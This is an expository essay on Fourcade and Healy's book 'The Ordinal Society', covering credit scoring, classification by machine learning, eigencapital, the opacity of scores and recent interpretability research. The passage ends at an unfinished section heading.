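# The Ordinal Society on Machine Learning, Prediction and Social Power

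## The book, its authors and its main claim

*The Ordinal Society* is a work of social theory about what happens when organizations measure nearly everything people do. Harvard University Press published it in 2024. Both authors are sociologists. Marion Fourcade, who is French, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Kieran Healy, whose research includes the consumer credit market, teaches at Duke University.

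Fourcade and Healy call the society they describe an ordinal society, one "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement." Automated ranking and matching create its order. Ranking places people higher or lower on a scale, and matching pairs a person with an offer, an employer, a partner or a price. Fourcade and Healy argue that because these methods look powerful, the hierarchies they produce look right, even when the data are bad or the results spurious. They call the outcome rationalized stratification, meaning inequality that apparently objective measurement produces and justifies. People whom the systems classify well tend to feel that what suits them is also morally correct, while those classified badly get harsher treatment, along with moral judgment.

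*Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, retells one of the book's clearest examples. Microsoft's TrueSkill system rates players of online games and updates the ratings after each match. It uses the ratings to list the best players on a public leaderboard and to pair opponents of about equal skill, which makes the games more enjoyable for everybody. A game's designers decide what winning means. But Fourcade and Healy see a general tendency to extend this kind of real-time ranking to work, credit and courtship, where success is harder to define and losing has more serious consequences.

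The title has a second meaning, which comes from *ordinateur*, the French word for a computer. Healy told the physicist Carroll in a podcast interview about the book that IBM's French branch asked a professor of Latin in the 1950s what to call its new machines. The professor proposed *ordinateur*, a word with theological roots that means one who brings order to the world.

### Naming, counting and ranking

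Fourcade had worked out the vocabulary before the book. In *Das Unbehagen an der Ordinalisierung*, Barnard and Fourcade (2021) distinguish nominal, cardinal and ordinal classification. A shopkeeper who shelves wine by village of origin makes a nominal judgment about what kind of thing each bottle is. Counting the stock is a cardinal judgment about how many bottles there are, and putting a wine with 92 points above one with 88 is an ordinal judgment about which is better. Barnard and Fourcade remark that a grower in Vosne-Romanée will insist that no one can compare the local red with that of Morey-St-Denis, a few kilometers away, although both are made from Pinot Noir grapes. A points scale places both wines in the same ranking.

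Ordinal judgment needs a common yardstick and an idea of what counts as higher on it, and numbers make that idea look neutral. Barnard and Fourcade illustrate this with intelligence testing. French experts long assessed intelligence through loosely defined qualities such as talent or virtue, while Americans turned early to IQ tests, which passed for more democratic because everyone faced the same measure. The single scale also made it easy to compare whole populations, and people used those comparisons to present the existing ethnic hierarchy as natural. This testing involved no computers, so the ordinal method's appeal and its usefulness in defending a hierarchy are older than the technology in the book.

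In practice, naming and ranking occur together. Something must have a name before anyone can rank it, as Healy put it to Carroll, and people rarely leave a set of names unranked for long. Ranking can also create categories, such as "gifted" children, who are defined by a cut-off on an IQ scale. Fourcade and Healy gave that example in 2025, when they answered critics in a review symposium in the *Socio-Economic Review*. They argued that many nominal judgments are now made with ordinal techniques, and that ranking has not displaced categories.

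### From credit scores to a theory of society

The argument began with American consumer credit, which Fourcade and Healy examined in *Classification Situations* (2013). They described how, over some twenty years, banks and fringe lenders began lending to households that the credit system had previously excluded. Lenders then used scores to sort these new borrowers and set their interest rates and loan terms, and the scores spread into insurance, real estate and employment. A person's place in such a system is a classification situation if it affects that person's life chances, Max Weber's term for the opportunities to obtain goods, income and position. Fourcade and Healy concluded that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations."

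In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) extended their argument from lenders to markets in general. They introduced the data imperative, the pressure on organizations to collect as much data as possible, and eigencapital, the advantage a person draws from how data systems measure and place them. Their 2013 article was about actuarial techniques, the statistical methods insurers and lenders use to price risk, but by 2017 they were also writing about learning systems that select their own variables. They described a sequence of dragnet, scoring and intervention, drawing on the surveillance files that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013, on credit scoring, and on a Facebook experiment that tested whether emotions spread through networks of friends.

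The 2024 book extends the argument to the state, citizenship and people's sense of themselves. In the first chapter, *The Box of Delights*, Fourcade and Healy start from the pleasure of new technology, and the later chapters follow the data from there.

| Chapter | Begins on page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: Valley Fever | 1 | The change from a web of static pages to one where users rate goods and each other |
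| 1. The Box of Delights | 33 | Why digital services please people, and what people give in return |
| 2. The Data Imperative | 67 | Why organizations gather data before they have a use for them |
| 3. Classification Situations | 100 | How models sort people, and the effect on life chances |
| 4. The Great Unbundling | 132 | Ownership and personalized prices once products send data back to the seller |
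| 5. Layered Financialization | 162 | The ties between digital technology and financial speculation |
| 6. The Road to Selfdom | 187 | Authenticity, distrust of experts and the ideal of the sovereign individual |
| 7. Ordinal Citizenship | 228 | Social inclusion through the measurement of individual merit |
| Conclusion: The Unbearable Rightness of Being Ranked | 259 | Why people want both to win at ranking and to stand outside it |

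Chapter 3 (pages 100–131) is the core of the machine-learning account, and *Every Relevant Detail* calls it the heart of the whole argument. The same review finds chapter 5 less convincing because the trade in meme stocks and digital collectibles involves speculation and hype but no ranking of people. The objection has some force, since the thesis is strongest where a score determines what somebody gets, and a speculative bubble needs no such score.

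### How a classifier differs from a written rule

A classifier is a model that learns from past examples to assign new cases to classes, often by computing a score or probability. By contrast, a programmer at a bank might write a rule to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. Somebody chose that rule, and anyone with access to it can read it. Early scoring schemes were closer to written rules of this kind. Around 1903, the insurer New York Life adopted a numerical rating system that gave a value to each of several factors in a patient's insurability, an example Fourcade and Healy take from the historian James Beniger.

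To build a classifier, the bank starts instead from a file of old loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. A training program puts provisional weights on the facts, predicts the outcome of every loan, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The result is a formula. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, the formula for the probability of default is

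p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are facts about the applicant, and training has set b and the two weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −3, each missed payment has a weight of 0.9, and the share of the credit limit in use has a weight of 2. An applicant who uses half the limit and has missed no payments gets a probability of about 0.12. A second applicant who also uses half the limit but has missed one payment gets about 0.25. These probabilities rank the two applicants. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.20, it also divides them into good and bad risks, which turns an ordinal score into a nominal label.

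People still choose the old loans and the cut-off, and define what counts as a default. But the training procedure sets the weights, and in more complex models it also determines which combinations of facts matter. *Seeing like a market* makes this point about machine learning and deep learning, and adds that most people who use such a system cannot see how it arrives at its predictions.

### Why there is so much data

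A classifier needs a large stock of past cases. Fourcade and Healy use the idea of a data imperative, which comes from the sociology of organizations, to explain why organizations have one. In a classic 1977 argument, John Meyer and Brian Rowan held that organizations adopt many practices because the people and institutions around them expect it, whether or not the work requires it. Fourcade and Healy argue that organizations collect data because professionals recommend it, other firms already do it, and the technology makes it possible. They consider the technology the strongest of these pressures. A firm stores chats, phone calls and images on the assumption that better software will one day make them usable. If it cannot find a use for the records itself, data brokers offer to merge, clean and categorize them.

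There is evidence that organizations collect more data than they use. Healy pointed out to Carroll that people who have shopped at Amazon for decades still get recommendations that make no sense to them. This is consistent with collecting data as a ritual, but also with collecting it as a bet on future profit, since storing a record costs little. The book does not choose between these explanations. In *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society* (2025), Bonnamy reads chapter 2 as presenting the imperative to collect data as both a ceremony and an economic strategy.

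Records are also of limited use unless an organization can tell which ones concern the same person. The US government supplied much of the solution with the Social Security number, which it created during the New Deal to track earnings for one program. The tax authority adopted the number in the early 1960s, a 1970 law required banks to collect it from customers, and by the early 2000s it was everywhere. *Seeing like a market* treats the number as vital to credit reporting because it let a credit record include more than any one bank knew about its own customers. Genicot, in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser* (2024), lists newer identifiers that the book adds, including device serial numbers, loyalty cards and biometric traits.

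The other source of data is people themselves. Fourcade and Healy use the term "Maussian bargain" for the exchange of free digital services for personal data, which people experience as a gift. The term refers to the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that a gift creates an obligation to give something back. Bonnamy gives the example of a fitness app that offers a free training program and receives a record of how long and how hard the user exercises. Nobody negotiates the terms, and the user may hardly notice giving something in return.

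Fourcade and Healy insist that people often gave this data eagerly because they liked the services. Healy told Carroll how exciting it was to download pictures of Mars as a student, even though he had no need for them. Early enthusiasts expected everyone to run their own website, but most people preferred to let a company handle the servers while they talked to their friends. Users also changed the products. A passage from page 60, quoted by A Working Library, describes enthusiastic users "overflowing" an application and pushing it toward purposes its owners had not planned. In *Tales of light and darkness*, their 2025 reply to four reviews, Fourcade and Healy still argued that resistance is weak partly because people often find these systems irresistible in use.

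In *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, the sociologist Nitsan Chorev (2025) objected that people's eagerness to join is not informed agreement. People do not fully know what they give up by being visible, Chorev argued, because companies mislead them or tell them too little, and privacy regulation varies considerably between jurisdictions. The book concedes that companies took some of the data covertly. In their reply, Fourcade and Healy denied that the outcome was inevitable. They traced it to when web companies turned to advertising for revenue, after which venture capital paid for the free services. The bargain therefore explains why people joined and stayed, but it does not show that they would have refused different terms.

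### Hierarchy and control

The emphasis on willing users separates the book from the best-known account of the same industry, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff describes a "behavioral surplus," data about behavior that firms take and turn into profit. Genicot notes that Fourcade and Healy follow Zuboff on how Google came to target advertising using the data traces its users left. Their own term, the "social substrate," shifts attention from the behavior of individual users to the relations among them.

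The larger difference is in what each account treats as the main danger. Zuboff stresses control, the power of companies to steer people, while Fourcade and Healy stress hierarchy. *Every Relevant Detail* describes control as the dominant theme in writing about digital life generally. If a system decides which financial offers a person sees, a critic of control asks whether the offers manipulate that person. Fourcade and Healy ask why a wealthy customer gets the good credit card while a heavy drinker gets the bad insurance plan, an example from their 2017 article. A system could produce that result even if everyone's choices remained formally free.

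*Every Relevant Detail* prefers the second approach and calls Zuboff's account "totalizing." The sociologist Greta Krippner, in the symposium to which Chorev contributed, found a "somewhat totalizing feel" in *The Ordinal Society* too. Fourcade and Healy answered that scoring is pervasive but does not govern every act, because social life keeps exceeding the systems that organize it. They do call scoring's status total, in that it is the first and most legitimate way for firms, governments and individuals to allocate things. Their account also still includes control, since the 2017 sequence ended with intervention in people's behavior.

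### Where machine learning comes in

That sequence, together with the book's emphasis on life chances, can be summarized as four steps: collection, analysis, ranking and allocation. Machine learning is used for analysis and ranking. For a loan, banks report payments to a credit bureau, and a training program finds the patterns associated with default. The resulting model scores each applicant, and a lender uses the score to set an interest rate. The score costs the applicant nothing until the lender decides what rate to attach to it. The borrower's payments at that rate then become part of the data used to train the next model.

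## How models sort and score people

The borrower from the earlier example, who has missed one payment and uses half of the available credit, might now apply for a mortgage. The borrower's card company and other lenders have long been reporting payments to the three large American credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. Software reduces the borrower's file to features, the measured facts that a model takes as inputs. In credit scoring, these are mainly how reliably the borrower has repaid loans, how much of the credit limit is in use, and how long the borrower has had credit. The model predicts the chance of default and converts it into a score. The most common score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850.

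*Comment and Reply*, a 2025 exchange among five sociologists including Brubaker and Fourcade, explains that credit bureaus calculate the scores but lenders choose the cutoffs, and that one lender may use several. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, has six minimum scores between 620 and 720 for loans that a human underwriter reviews. The minimum depends on factors such as the borrower's other debts and whether the loan is for a purchase or a refinancing. A borrower with a score of 670 can therefore qualify for one loan but not another.

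A borrower who is refused a loan may have to rent for more years, and one who is charged a high interest rate has less money each month for other bills. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy cite the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas, who calls the use of credit records by employers and landlords "off-label" and notes that it feeds back into later scores. Someone who loses a job offer because of a low score will find it harder to raise the score.

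The features also depend on more than the borrower's conduct. Brubaker and colleagues recount that banks cut credit card limits during the 2008 financial crisis, and many people's scores fell although their behavior had not changed. Suppose the borrower owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit, and the bank lowers the limit to $1,250. The borrower is now using 80 percent of the limit instead of 50 percent. With the invented weights from before, the predicted probability of default rises from 0.25 to 0.38.

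### Wider access at different prices

A borrower whom a lender has scored is in what Fourcade and Healy call a classification situation. They adapted the term from Weber, who held that people share a class situation when the same cause shapes their chances in a market. Later sociologists looked for that cause mainly in people's jobs. *Classification Situations* examines how firms classify their customers. It argues that a scoring system can group people who had no earlier connection, and that these partly artificial groups can still affect people's lives much as classes do.

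Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy distinguished boundary classifications, which decide who may enter a market, from within-market classifications, which set the terms for people already inside it. Redlining was a boundary classification, in which banks refused to serve whole neighborhoods, usually because of race. Scoring let lenders assess riskier customers individually and charge them more. The British trade magazine *The Banker* advised banks to stop lending at low margins to accountants, lawyers and civil servants, and to seek out the customers they used to turn away.

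According to Federal Reserve figures cited in the article, the share of American households with a transaction account, such as a checking account, rose from 85 to 92 percent between 1989 and 2007, and from 56 to 75 percent among the poorest fifth. Fourcade and Healy acknowledge that having an account does not guarantee access to credit. Since the mid-1980s, more people in practically every social group except the most privileged had also reported difficulty getting regular credit. But an account did let people take out payday loans, which are expensive advances against the next paycheck, because payday lenders, unlike pawnbrokers, require one.

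From the late 1980s, the gap between the interest rates that high-scoring and low-scoring borrowers paid widened greatly for mortgages, car loans and consumer loans. Deregulation also contributed. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not enforce their caps on interest rates against nationally chartered banks based in other states, and banks moved to the states with the most lenient laws. Under strict caps, lenders could have calculated the same scores but could not have charged low scorers so much. The figures therefore support a claim about the combined effect of scoring and deregulation, but they do not separate the two.

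Fourcade and Healy call the people who remained outside the system the "Lumpenscoretariat." Most are poor, and they have either no score or one too low to be useful. Fourcade and Healy's argument applies most strongly to the United States, where people often borrow to pay for things that a welfare state might provide. In a 2009 federal survey of people who had bank accounts but also used fringe lenders, 38 percent relied on those lenders for basic expenses. Many countries with stronger welfare states had no private credit bureaus. France had about 0.17 credit cards per adult, compared with 5.2 in the United States.

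### New classes and old inequalities

American lenders may not use race, sex or marital status to decide who gets a loan, so credit scoring classifies people by their recorded behavior. The book calls the resulting classes "post-demographic" (p. 104). *Every Relevant Detail* gives the example of an advertising system that groups people who buy cat food, live in Ann Arbor and read e-books. The group can include men and women, rich and poor, and it can include one of two sisters with the same upbringing but not the other.

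Old inequalities can still reappear in these classes without anyone intending it. Suppose that borrowers with one missed payment default equally often whatever their race, but that past discrimination has left Black families with smaller savings, so they miss payments more often. A model that ignores race will score identical records identically but give Black borrowers lower scores on average. Adding race to the model would not improve its predictions, because the payment records already reflect the difference. In the book, Fourcade and Healy write that group differences which the law throws out the door "come back in through the window" (pp. 242–43). In their part of the 2025 exchange, they write that American lending outcomes do not appear racially biased after controlling for credit scores, but that the scores themselves correlate strongly with race.

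Companies can also use behavioral data to reconstruct a category that the law restricts. Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity" from behavior such as the music they liked. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this measure to choose who saw ads for rental housing, and in 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups and removed the option for housing and other sensitive ads. The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2026, thinks antidiscrimination law is poorly suited to individual scores, because it responds to the harm of treating people as members of a group. An individual score appears to meet the law's requirement of individual treatment while reproducing many of the same group differences.

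Chorev finds the book inconsistent about inequality. If the ordinal society is wholly new, it should produce new inequalities, but the book often presents it as reproducing or magnifying old ones. Chorev also considers the 2013 article subtler, because it described how discrimination continued through pricing after people had gained access to the market. In Chorev's view, the book focuses on the fact that discrimination persists, without examining how it does so once people are included.

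Both claims can be true, since a class defined in a new way can still consist largely of people from the same existing groups. To measure this overlap, researchers would have to compare how much scores vary within racial, gender and income groups with how much they vary between them. In 2013 Fourcade and Healy said only that the overlap might be substantial in specific cases.

### Whether scores weaken groups

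People may find it hard to organize if scoring puts them in classes they do not recognize. Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman made this argument in *The Person of the Category* (2022) by comparing car insurance with credit. A traditional insurer assigns each driver to a cell in a table, such as unmarried women of 20 with driver training who drive for pleasure, and charges everyone in the cell the same rate. A credit scorecard gives points for separate attributes and adds them up. Drivers in a cell share a few characteristics that they can name and protest about, while borrowers with the same score may have nothing else in common. Krippner and Hirschman point out that a long fight over gender in American insurance pricing began in the 1980s, whereas the fight over gender in credit faded soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s.

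The antidiscrimination law of 1974 might explain why the credit dispute faded. Krippner and Hirschman reply that scoring allowed discrimination to continue by other means, and that feminists understood this at the time. But they compare two industries under different laws, so the comparison cannot show how much of the contrast is due to scoring.

Brubaker agreed with most of the argument of The Ordinal Society but thought that "classification" was the wrong word for scoring. For Brubaker, classifying people means setting up lasting categories and assigning people to them, as states have done with race and nationality. A score measures people along a scale. Lenders do set cutoffs on the scale, but each cutoff serves one purpose and differs from lender to lender. Brubaker therefore sees scoring as an alternative to classification that links a person's rewards more to what the person does, as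 recorded in data, and less to what the person is. Machine learning uses the term "classifier", but Brubaker does not think this makes scoring a form of classification, because a spam filter only decides whether a message belongs to one given category. Brubaker also does not expect the move to scoring to reduce inequality. Categories are rough approximations, and finer measurement could tie rewards and punishments even more closely to differences between people.

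Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Categories All the Way Down*, called scores and classifications "dual to one another," meaning that anyone who has one can derive the other. They returned to the idea in *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, their contribution to the 2025 exchange, with a worked example using counts of car accidents from a statistics textbook by Alan Agresti.

| Gender | Location | Seatbelt | Injured | Not injured | Odds of injury |
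|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Urban | No | 996 | 7,287 | 0.137 |
| Women | Urban | Yes | 759 | 11,587 | 0.066 |
| Women | Rural | No | 973 | 3,246 | 0.300 |
| Women | Rural | Yes | 757 | 6,134 | 0.123 |
| Men | Urban | No | 812 | 10,381 | 0.078 |
| Men | Urban | Yes | 380 | 10,969 | 0.035 |
| Men | Rural | No | 1,084 | 6,123 | 0.177 |
| Men | Rural | Yes | 513 | 6,693 | 0.077 |

The odds of injury are the number of injured people divided by the number of uninjured people. Among women in urban crashes without seatbelts, 996 were injured and 7,287 were not, so the odds are 996 / 7,287 = 0.137. With seatbelts, they are 759 / 11,587 = 0.066. These are the odds of injury once a crash has happened, but Fourcade and Healy note that the same method would work for the risk of crashing.

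An insurer could use the table as it stands and charge each row a different premium. It could also turn the same data into a personal score by giving each attribute a weight. For women, using natural logarithms of the odds, a simple version is

log odds = −1.99 − 0.74 × seatbelt + 0.79 × rural

Here "seatbelt" and "rural" are 1 if the description fits the person and 0 otherwise. An urban woman without a seatbelt scores −1.99 (odds of 0.137). With a seatbelt, she scores −2.73 (odds of about 0.066). The formula uses only a person's attributes, with no groups, yet it reproduces the first three rows of the table apart from rounding.

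The formula does not reproduce the fourth case, a rural woman with a seatbelt. Her score of −1.94 corresponds to odds of 0.144, but the table has 0.123. The two differ because women with seatbelts had 52 percent lower odds of injury than women without them in urban crashes and 59 percent lower odds in rural ones, while the formula has a single weight for seatbelts. Fitting the weights to all the rows at once would only spread the error across them. Removing the error requires an interaction, in this case an extra weight of −0.15 that applies only to women wearing seatbelts in rural crashes. The risk factors that Fourcade and Healy print equal the observed odds in all eight rows, which implies a model with every interaction included.

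Fourcade and Healy then added age to the model and listed the scores of ten randomly selected people. A 42-year-old man in an urban crash without a seatbelt and a 52-year-old man in a rural crash wearing one both scored 8. Everyone has a personal score, but few people have a unique one. FICO scores are whole numbers, so hundreds of millions of Americans share only 551 possible scores, and lenders often reduce these to labels such as "prime" and "subprime." Fourcade and Healy argue that such labels can become identities and a basis for politics, just as older categories did. They think collective action is difficult because of the volume and speed of the data, and above all because the data are behavioral, whether an organization arranges them as groups or as attributes.

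In their rejoinder, Krippner and Hirschman accepted the mathematics and withdrew the suggestion that each borrower gets a unique score. They said instead that people reach their scores by different paths. Of the two men who scored 8, for example, one had no seatbelt and the other was in a rural area. Krippner and Hirschman also agreed that being refused credit is a social experience, and that "subprime borrowers" could become a political group. They maintained that this is less likely because the scoring system itself creates the group, whereas age, gender and marital status exist outside the insurer's table. For the same reason, they rejected Brubaker's view that scoring does not classify at all.

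The main reply to Fourcade and Healy was that the mathematics of a classification differs from its phenomenology, or how people experience and use it. Custom and regulation can keep an organization from converting groups into attributes even when the conversion is mathematically easy, as Krippner has found in insurance. The size of real models also supports this reply. The accident table has eight rows, but a table for twenty yes-or-no attributes would need more than a million, and no borrower could find out who else was in the same row. The example proves that data can be expressed as groups or as attributes, but not that people can organize equally well around both.

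### Eigencapital

Eigencapital is the advantage a person gets from all the measurements recorded about them, including scores from individual lenders. Fourcade and Healy describe it on page 117 as a vector, or list of numbers, that would represent a person's "position in the multidimensional space of classification situations." The word "capital" comes from Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who argued that education, taste and connections can benefit people much as money does.

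The advantage of having a digital record is easiest to see when someone lacks one. *Seeing like a market* recounts an experiment by the sociologist Janet Vertesi, who tried to keep her pregnancy from leaving any digital trace. When Vertesi's husband tried to buy $500 worth of Amazon gift cards with cash, the store told him that it had to report such transactions to the authorities. A customer with an ordinary card would have had a record to support the purchase.

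"Eigen" refers to eigenvectors, which statisticians use to summarize large tables of data. In network analysis, an eigenvector can also measure status. The idea is that a person's status depends on the status of the people who hold that person in regard, and the standard formula is

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the status of person i, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if person j regards person i highly and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the status of everyone who regards person i highly, and the constant λ keeps the numbers on a common scale. Because each person's status depends on other people's, a computer has to solve for all of them together. For five people in a row who each regard only their immediate neighbors highly, the solution is 0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.50, with λ at about 1.73. The second and third people each have two admirers, but the third has higher status because those admirers have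 more combined status. Google's PageRank applied a similar principle to web pages, and the book draws on it to describe status as the high regard of people who are themselves highly regarded (p. 268).

This is only an analogy in the case of eigencapital. Fourcade and Healy do not compute eigencapital for anyone, and they concede that nobody has gathered all the necessary data in one place. In 2017 they wrote that it existed "mainly in potentia." They also distinguished it from a person's value to a particular firm. Someone with very little eigencapital can be a valuable customer; companies pay well, for example, for lists of people with gambling problems.

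Chorev interpreted eigencapital as a single ranking that is starting to emerge, and asked who would want one. A card company and a university need to know different things about a person, so each should prefer its own measure. Chorev found little evidence of a move toward a single ranking outside China, and thought China might be an exception because its government is so centralized. Some passages in the book support this reading, such as the reference to "one score that will bind them all" (p. 129).

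In their 2025 reply to Chorev, Fourcade and Healy denied expecting everyone to have one total score. Eigencapital has many measures, they wrote, and a credit score represents it about as poorly as a single diploma represents cultural capital. Even credit has several competing scores, and China has several social credit systems. This answers the objection but makes eigencapital harder to test. If the measures are largely unrelated, a person has many separate advantages and no general one. Researchers could check Fourcade and Healy's expectation in *Categories All the Way Down* that classification situations will become more coherent, and more consequential, to the extent that different markets share data and methods.

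Chorev also objected that adding scores together leaves out how people convert one kind of capital into another, a question that interested Bourdieu. Newly rich parents do this, for example, when they send their children to elite schools. Chorev suggested studying online influencers, who may start with little conventional capital and turn popularity into income. Fourcade and Healy agreed that conversion matters. They added that researchers usually have to infer how much cultural capital a person has, while an influencer's following is a number from the start, which makes it easier to exchange for money.

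## How opaque scores come to be treated as facts

An applicant who wants to contest a score has to find out how it was produced. In *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), Fourcade and Healy describe three obstacles to this, drawn from Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep many formulas secret. Most people lack the training to read a formula even if they can get it. And a model that has learned its rules from data may follow rules that even specialists cannot put into words. A court can order a company to disclose its formula, and an applicant can hire an expert to read it, but neither step helps if the expert cannot interpret the model.

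Fourcade and Healy argued that scores are also hard to understand because they are built on other organizations' categories. In their example, a bank that changes a customer's credit limit also changes the customer's score. Even if the scoring company published its entire formula, the customer still would not know why the bank changed the limit.

The same layering did great damage in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities, cut the bundles into slices, and bundled the slices again. Fourcade and Healy, drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, write that traders lost sight of the declining quality of the underlying mortgages and of the chance that many securities would fail together. MacKenzie thought the traders partly believed in their tools and partly had a financial interest in acting as though the tools were good.

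Fourcade and Healy illustrated the problem of learned rules with Google's image-recognition software, which in 2015 labeled Black people as gorillas. According to their 2017 article, Google could not correct this error inside the classifier, so it stopped the software from tagging any photo as "gorilla." They also wrote that it was often impossible in practice to identify the role of individual inputs in a deep-learning model, which passes data through many layers of processing. Lenders were then only beginning to try such models for credit scoring.

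### What researchers can now explain

Researchers can explain more about neural networks today than they could in 2017. The layers of a neural network contain units called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs and passes it on. For years, many researchers thought that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. So researchers often trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original.

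Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

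A month later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which supports part of this view. The study looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated texts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

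In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another language model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

An explanation can be very long even when each part is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token, or piece of text, to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

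An explanation can also be plausible and wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several common interpretability methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

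The 2017 article's claim that the reasoning of the most advanced models is impenetrable to the human mind is now too strong. But the new research does little to help a rejected loan applicant. It mainly concerns language models, while a lender's model predicts default from a borrower's file. The applicant needs to know which entries in the file lowered the score and whether they are correct. Better tools might help an engineer trace an error like Google's, but they cannot make a company disclose its formula or a bank justify a lower credit limit.

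### What American lenders must tell applicants

American law deals with this through the notice of refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a particular number of reasons.

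In May 2022 the bureau issued a circular that applied these duties to "black-box" models (FedFin 2022). It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of them. The regulation stayed in force, so lenders that use complex models must still give applicants specific reasons.

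Another rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, eliminated the regulation's "effects test," which covered neutral practices with unequal results, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Cooley lists three changes, none of them to refusal notices. An individual applicant can therefore still expect reasons for a refusal, but borrowers who do worse as a group under a neutral score can no longer use the effects test to challenge it.

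These reasons are only as reliable as the method that produces them. With a complex model, a lender may use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score. Meloux and colleagues include feature attribution among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. A refusal notice could therefore give a specific reason that is wrong.

### From a ranking to a social fact

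Opacity makes a score hard to contest, but people also submit to scores whose inputs they can see. Émile Durkheim used the term "social fact" for a collective arrangement that constrains individuals from outside. In *Categories All the Way Down*, Fourcade and Healy apply the term to the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Neither the state nor a professional association sponsors the ranking. Its weights are open to question, but anyone can see that it combines the test scores and grades of admitted students, the schools' spending, and a survey of their reputation among deans, lawyers and judges.

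Applicants use the published ranking to compare schools, and deans use it to judge where their own school stands. Schools then concentrate on what the ranking counts. Some of these efforts conflict with other goals, since a school with a given pool of applicants may be unable to raise both its test scores and its measured diversity. The next year's data reflect the schools' responses to the previous ranking. Deans and lawyers also answer a survey about reputations that earlier rankings helped to form. After enough rounds, the order looks like a natural property of the schools.

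According to *Every Relevant Detail*, the magazine probably did not set out to redefine quality in legal education. The paper cites the book's observation that administrators at first liked the ranking because it made their sense of status visible (p. 265). A school cannot easily leave such a system once all the others take part. In 2017 Harvard Law School decided to accept a general graduate admissions test in place of the usual law-school test, to broaden its intake. Fourcade and Healy comment that only very prestigious institutions can make such moves, and that even Harvard replaced one standardized test with another.

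The law-school ranking involves no machine learning, so it shows that a score can become a social fact without an opaque model. Fourcade and Healy were more tentative about newer classifiers, writing in 2017 that these could produce the same effect on a larger scale because the criteria fade from view and leave only categories that seem to describe the world.

TrueSkill, the book's example from online games (pp. 267–268), ranks players in real time. It keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Tiers of players follow from the ranking without anyone defining them. Fourcade and Healy describe the spread of such methods beyond games as a move from closed worlds to the open world of social life. *Every Relevant Detail* gives dating apps and the mutual ratings of drivers and passengers on Uber and Lyft as examples.

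The comparison has an important limit, because errors in game ratings are easier to correct. A player whose rating is too low will keep winning until it rises. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so a score that is too low may stay that way.

Computer scientists study such loops under the name performative prediction, a theory separate from the book's. In a 2020 paper with that title, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt call a prediction performative if using a model changes the data that the model predicts. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data then changes nothing, even though a different model might have led to different behavior and smaller errors. In a 2024 experiment, Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano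 and Hardt used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results at random. Results that the extension moved down from the top received markedly fewer clicks, so clicks reflect a result's position as well as its quality.

### Why a score seems deserved

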